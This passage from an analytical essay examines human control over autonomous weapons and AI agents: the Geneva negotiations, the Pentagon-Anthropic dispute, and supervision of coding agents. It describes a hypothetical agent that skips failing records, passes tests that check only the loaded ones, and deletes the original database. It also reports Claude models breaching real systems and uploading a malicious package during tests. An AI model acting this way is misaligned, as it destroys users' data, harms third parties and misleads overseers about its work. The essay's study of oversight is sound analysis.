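Other participants cared a good deal about the term. In March 2026 the US delegation refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Many delegations thought the US wording was too weak to protect civilians. By September the wording had become "control and human judgment", in which "human" modifies only "judgment". Bonnie Docherty, delivering Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), urged states to apply "human" to both nouns.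 Greece also preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript.

### Are the standards too vague?

Critics of these phrases can find support among people who use them. Horowitz and Scharre warn that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" may be only "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that appears to settle the argument while shifting it to the meaning of "meaningful". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) records that delegates were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant in September 2025. The ICRC still preferred the older phrase in November 2026, when it used "meaningful human control" in the title of its *Autonomous weapons* (2026), an appeal to states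 to preserve such control.

The usual answer is that the right level of control depends on the context. Horowitz and Scharre describe soldiers who enter a building and have a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. The commander who sent them may have had hours to decide. A pilot bombing a fixed target may have had no part in choosing it, because lawyers, staff and commanders chose it beforehand. A single minimum time for deliberation would either make the soldiers' decisions unlawful or be so short that it barely constrained the planners.

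This is a good argument against a single number, but a government should still give numbers for a particular weapon. Before the ship sails, a navy can find out how many tracks an operator can check in a minute, what information the operator has that doesn't come from the same computer, and how quickly the stop button takes effect. The Geneva limits on duration, area and engagements are similarly practical, although the text gives no values for them.

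Horowitz and Scharre also argue that a definition is impractical if it rules out weapons that armed forces already use without controversy, and they count supervised missile defences among these. This is surely right as political advice, since states would reject such a definition. The argument is weaker as evidence that the supervisors are in control, because decades of use show only that governments tolerate the risk. The Patriot is one of these defences, and the paper itself uses its 2003 shootdowns as an example of an accountability gap.

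Vague wording helps states agree, but they may not be agreeing to the same thing. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said when it joined the consensus in September 2026 that "control and human judgment" did not mean constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A state that wanted an operator watching every attack could accept the same words.

### Control before launch

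The standards differ partly because they place control at different moments. Ekelhof, who spoke to more than fifty military practitioners and attended targeting courses and exercises, argues that the debate focuses too much on the moment when a weapon finds and attacks its target. NATO's targeting process has six phases, and that moment comes in the fifth. By then, staff have narrowed down the targets, matched a weapon to each, and estimated the harm to civilians. A crew that never sees its target may be carrying out a decision that dozens of people have examined.

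A delegate in Geneva made a similar argument during the debate on which weapons to exclude from the text. According to a United Nations transcript, the delegate said that once the people planning an attack have determined the specific target, a human has already made the critical judgement, no matter when the weapon carries out the attack.

The argument is strongest for fixed targets and short delays. Ekelhof herself describes a hospital that insurgents use as a command centre. A week later the insurgents may have left and local people may have moved back in. A strike that was lawful when the planners approved it would then kill patients, and only someone with fresh information could prevent that. Limits on how long a weapon may operate are valuable because they leave less time for the facts behind people's judgement to change before the attack.

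Planning also offers less control over defences such as the Patriot. Ekelhof leaves them out of her analysis because forces defending themselves have little time to plan and use no elaborate targeting process. The ship's officers can choose the firing mode, what counts as a threat and the areas in which the system may fire, but they can't study the eight missiles in advance.

Her argument also implies that if people exercise much of their control during planning, they can lose it there, even when a weapon keeps a human in the loop. When Ekelhof was writing, American analysts could process only 10 to 15 per cent of the video that surveillance drones collected, and the Pentagon had set up Project Maven to automate part of the work. Such software may increase analysts' control by showing them connections they would have missed, but it may also select which footage they see and label the people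 in it as combatants or as hostile. An officer who then approves each strike individually is choosing from options that software has already narrowed. The Department of Defense directive would not treat that software as an autonomous weapon, because the directive covers only weapons.

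## Do the loop categories work for AI agents in general?

In February 2026 the meaning of "out of the loop" became part of a contract dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Claude is a general-purpose model, not a weapon. It can also work as an AI agent, carrying out a task over many steps by taking actions such as running commands.

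### What Anthropic and the Pentagon meant

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that remove people from the loop "entirely" and automate both the choice of target and the attack. He did not oppose such weapons in principle and thought they might be critical to national defence. But he argued that the best current AI systems were not reliable enough to power them, and that proper safeguards did not yet exist. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he treated oversight as a separate problem from reliability and said that a large army of drones with no human soldiers to decide whom to shoot would worry him.

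The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, seemed to agree when he wrote that the military did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to ClickOrlando's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026). But "involvement" is a much weaker word than "loop", because the crew that launches a Harpy is involved in the attack even though the drone finds the target radar by itself.

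In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that one of the two reasons for refusing a written ban was that law and Pentagon policy already barred the uses that worried Anthropic. This is hard to reconcile with Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons after senior review. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a January Pentagon memo had apparently removed the directive's requirement of human judgement, though the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) still listed the requirement in April.

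Michael's other reason, which seems closer to the real disagreement, was that the Pentagon had to prepare for what China was doing and would not sign away its ability to defend the country "in writing to a company". He traced the clash to a debate about Golden Dome, a planned missile defence programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He also told Amodei that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons, in an email quoted in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). However, the directive makes a distinction of that kind by exempting some supervised defences from review.

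The two sides also argued about whether Anthropic wanted a place in the loop. Michael accused the company of seeking "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. That policy was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or see how the department was using Claude.

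On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to label the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI, a competitor, accepted "any lawful use". On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. But on 25 September an appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a designation made under a different law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was by then close to moving its classified AI work to other suppliers. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,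 thought the full court would probably grant one.

The litigation is about retaliation, procedure and security risk, so it is unlikely to settle what a fully autonomous weapon is. The dispute was also largely about what would be permitted in the future. As of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

### A coding agent by day and overnight

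Programmers face a similar choice when they use a coding agent, which writes and runs software. Suppose a programmer asks one to move customer records to a new database. If the agent shows each command and waits for approval, the programmer is in the loop. If it runs commands by itself while the programmer watches, ready to stop it, the programmer is on the loop. If the programmer leaves it running overnight and reads the results in the morning, the programmer is out of the loop.

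Much of what is true of weapons is also true of AI agents. If the programmer takes a phone call, an agent that needs approval waits, while one that acts unless vetoed carries on. Autonomy belongs to a task rather than the whole system, as Scharre argued about weapons. A programmer may let the agent read any file but insist on approving every change. Overnight, the programmer controls the agent only through limits set before leaving: a copy of the records instead of the live ones, no password for the payment system, a spending cap and a time at which the run ends.

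The comparison is weaker when it comes to the moment that matters. The officer at a ship's console knows that the decision is whether to fire. The agent's work might go like this:

1. It finds that 3 per cent of the records have badly formatted addresses and will not load.
2. It writes a script that skips any record that fails.
3. It runs its tests, which pass because they check only the records that loaded.
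4. It deletes the old database to free up space.

Only the last command destroys anything. By then the programmer sees a successful test and some routine tidying, and may well approve. The mistake was in the second step, which looked sensible. Requiring the programmer to approve every command might not have saved the records, because the harm came from the combination of commands.

One person may also supervise many agents. If an agent issues 120 commands an hour and the programmer needs 15 seconds to check each (both figures are invented), one agent takes up half of the programmer's time and two take up all of it. With ten agents, the programmer can check only a fifth of the commands. The officer facing eight missiles has a similar problem, but a delay there could sink the ship, whereas work on the database can usually wait. Requiring approval still takes time and money, but programmers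 can keep it for some actions much more easily than a navy can, provided they know which actions to choose.

### Which actions resemble firing?

A payment is probably the closest match to "select and engage", because someone or something chooses the payee and the amount, then sends the money. A manager who approves five named invoices has selected the targets, but one who tells an agent to pay whatever falls due has set only a category, as the Harpy's crew does.

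Deletion is harder to classify because the same command that harmlessly removes a copy can also destroy the only original. A developer who releases a faulty program can withdraw it from a public repository but cannot remove it from the computers of everyone who has already installed it. The user cannot easily undo these actions alone, often because they affect other people. That seems a better test for requiring approval than the name of the command.

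Requiring approval before an agent pays, deletes or releases anything would still miss some harm. An agent could leak a confidential file by pasting it into a web search, without doing any of those things. It could also write a harmless-looking script that deletes records a week later, after the programmer has stopped watching. Restricting what the agent's account can reach would help in both cases, while a prompt before each "delete" command would not.

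### How people supervise agents in practice

The best evidence on everyday use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with agents that other developers had built on its models. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

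Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. The two trends fit together if people shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which means moving from in the loop to on the loop. The figures do not measure whether they step in at the right moments. A user may interrupt because the agent is slow or because they have changed their mind, and still miss the script that skips records.

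On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. The loop categories do not clearly cover stops that the agent initiates. A person who hears from the agent only when it is uncertain does not approve each action, may not be watching, and depends on the agent to recognise when it needs help.

Among the other developers' agents, about 73 per cent of actions appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8 per cent, or 8,000 in every million, appeared irreversible. These are rough estimates, because Claude classified the actions from the traffic that Anthropic could see.

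Limits set before launch can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during the company's own cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases, but judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real. A supervisor who believed the tests were simulated would have had little reason to stop the models.

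### Scales of agent autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a finer scale, which ranks agents by the user's role, from operator (least autonomous) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer (most autonomous). These names can mislead readers who come from the weapons debate. "Approver" is the second most autonomous level, because the agent consults the user only when it is stuck or reaches a consequential action. At the top level, the observer can still monitor the agent and switch it off. In weapons terms that user is on the loop, so the scale does not distinguish a programmer who is watching the agent from one who is asleep.

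*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much of a program the model controls. The scale runs from models whose output has no effect on what the program does next to models that write and run new code. The shop's coding agent would probably rank near the top in all three settings, because its abilities stay the same whether or not the programmer is there. Anthropic's 2026 study instead scored individual actions from 1 to 10, with separate scores for autonomy and risk. These scores can distinguish an unsupervised agent that sorts photographs from one that moves money.

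Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, so developers should stop short of full autonomy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre retold his favourite example of what a person adds. In 1983, Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov knew that the system was new, thought that an attack with only five missiles made no sense, and called the radar stations, which had detected nothing. He reported a malfunction. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that a modern language model might be able to weigh such context too. That is a fair reply to the example, but it leaves open how often the model would be right.

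Anthropic's study argues for supervised delegation, in which people can notice trouble and intervene but don't have to approve every action. It argues that requiring approval every time would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the database example supports it for routine commands. The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, since an agent under effective supervision is not fully autonomous in the sense that Mitchell and colleagues fear. They differ most over the overnight run. A ban seems excessive if the agent has only a copy of the records, but Mitchell and colleagues' argument is much stronger if it has the live database and the company's bank account.

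### When AI plans the attack and a person gives the order

Amodei said the Pentagon used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, which neither of his two exceptions ruled out. News reports also linked Claude to the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A model used in these ways can influence an attack without being part of a weapon.

Tan describes a more ambitious version that the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which agents use incoming data to propose courses of action to commanders and can plan, test and carry out steps of their own. It is unclear where this would fall in the Pentagon's categories. Tan argues that AI is already advising on or automating parts of the kill chain in the war in Iran, both before and after a weapon is fired, and that autonomy may eventually lie mainly in the network connecting the weapons.

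An agent might examine 200 possible targets, discard 190 and present the other ten to an officer, who approves eight. The officer chooses every target that the force attacks, and so is in the loop by any of the usual definitions. But the agent decides which 190 the officer never sees, and probably writes the summaries of the ten. If it mislabels a school bus as a troop carrier, the officer may have no other information to check the label against. Automation bias would make the problem worse, but even a sceptical officer cannot assess evidence that the agent left out.

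The Geneva text would probably not cover this arrangement. Planning software could in principle be part of an autonomous weapon as the text defines it, but the exclusion for targets that people have determined would apply, because the officer has formally determined all eight targets.

The loop categories are more accurate when applied to each task separately. The officer is in the loop for ordering the attack but out of it for narrowing down the candidates. An armed force could bring the officer back into that earlier task by showing them a sample of the discarded targets and the original images behind each recommendation. Reviewing these takes time, which a commander may not want to spend. Scharre expects competition for speed to push people further back, until they resemble a coach on the sidelines who can change the general instructions but cannot intervene in the play.
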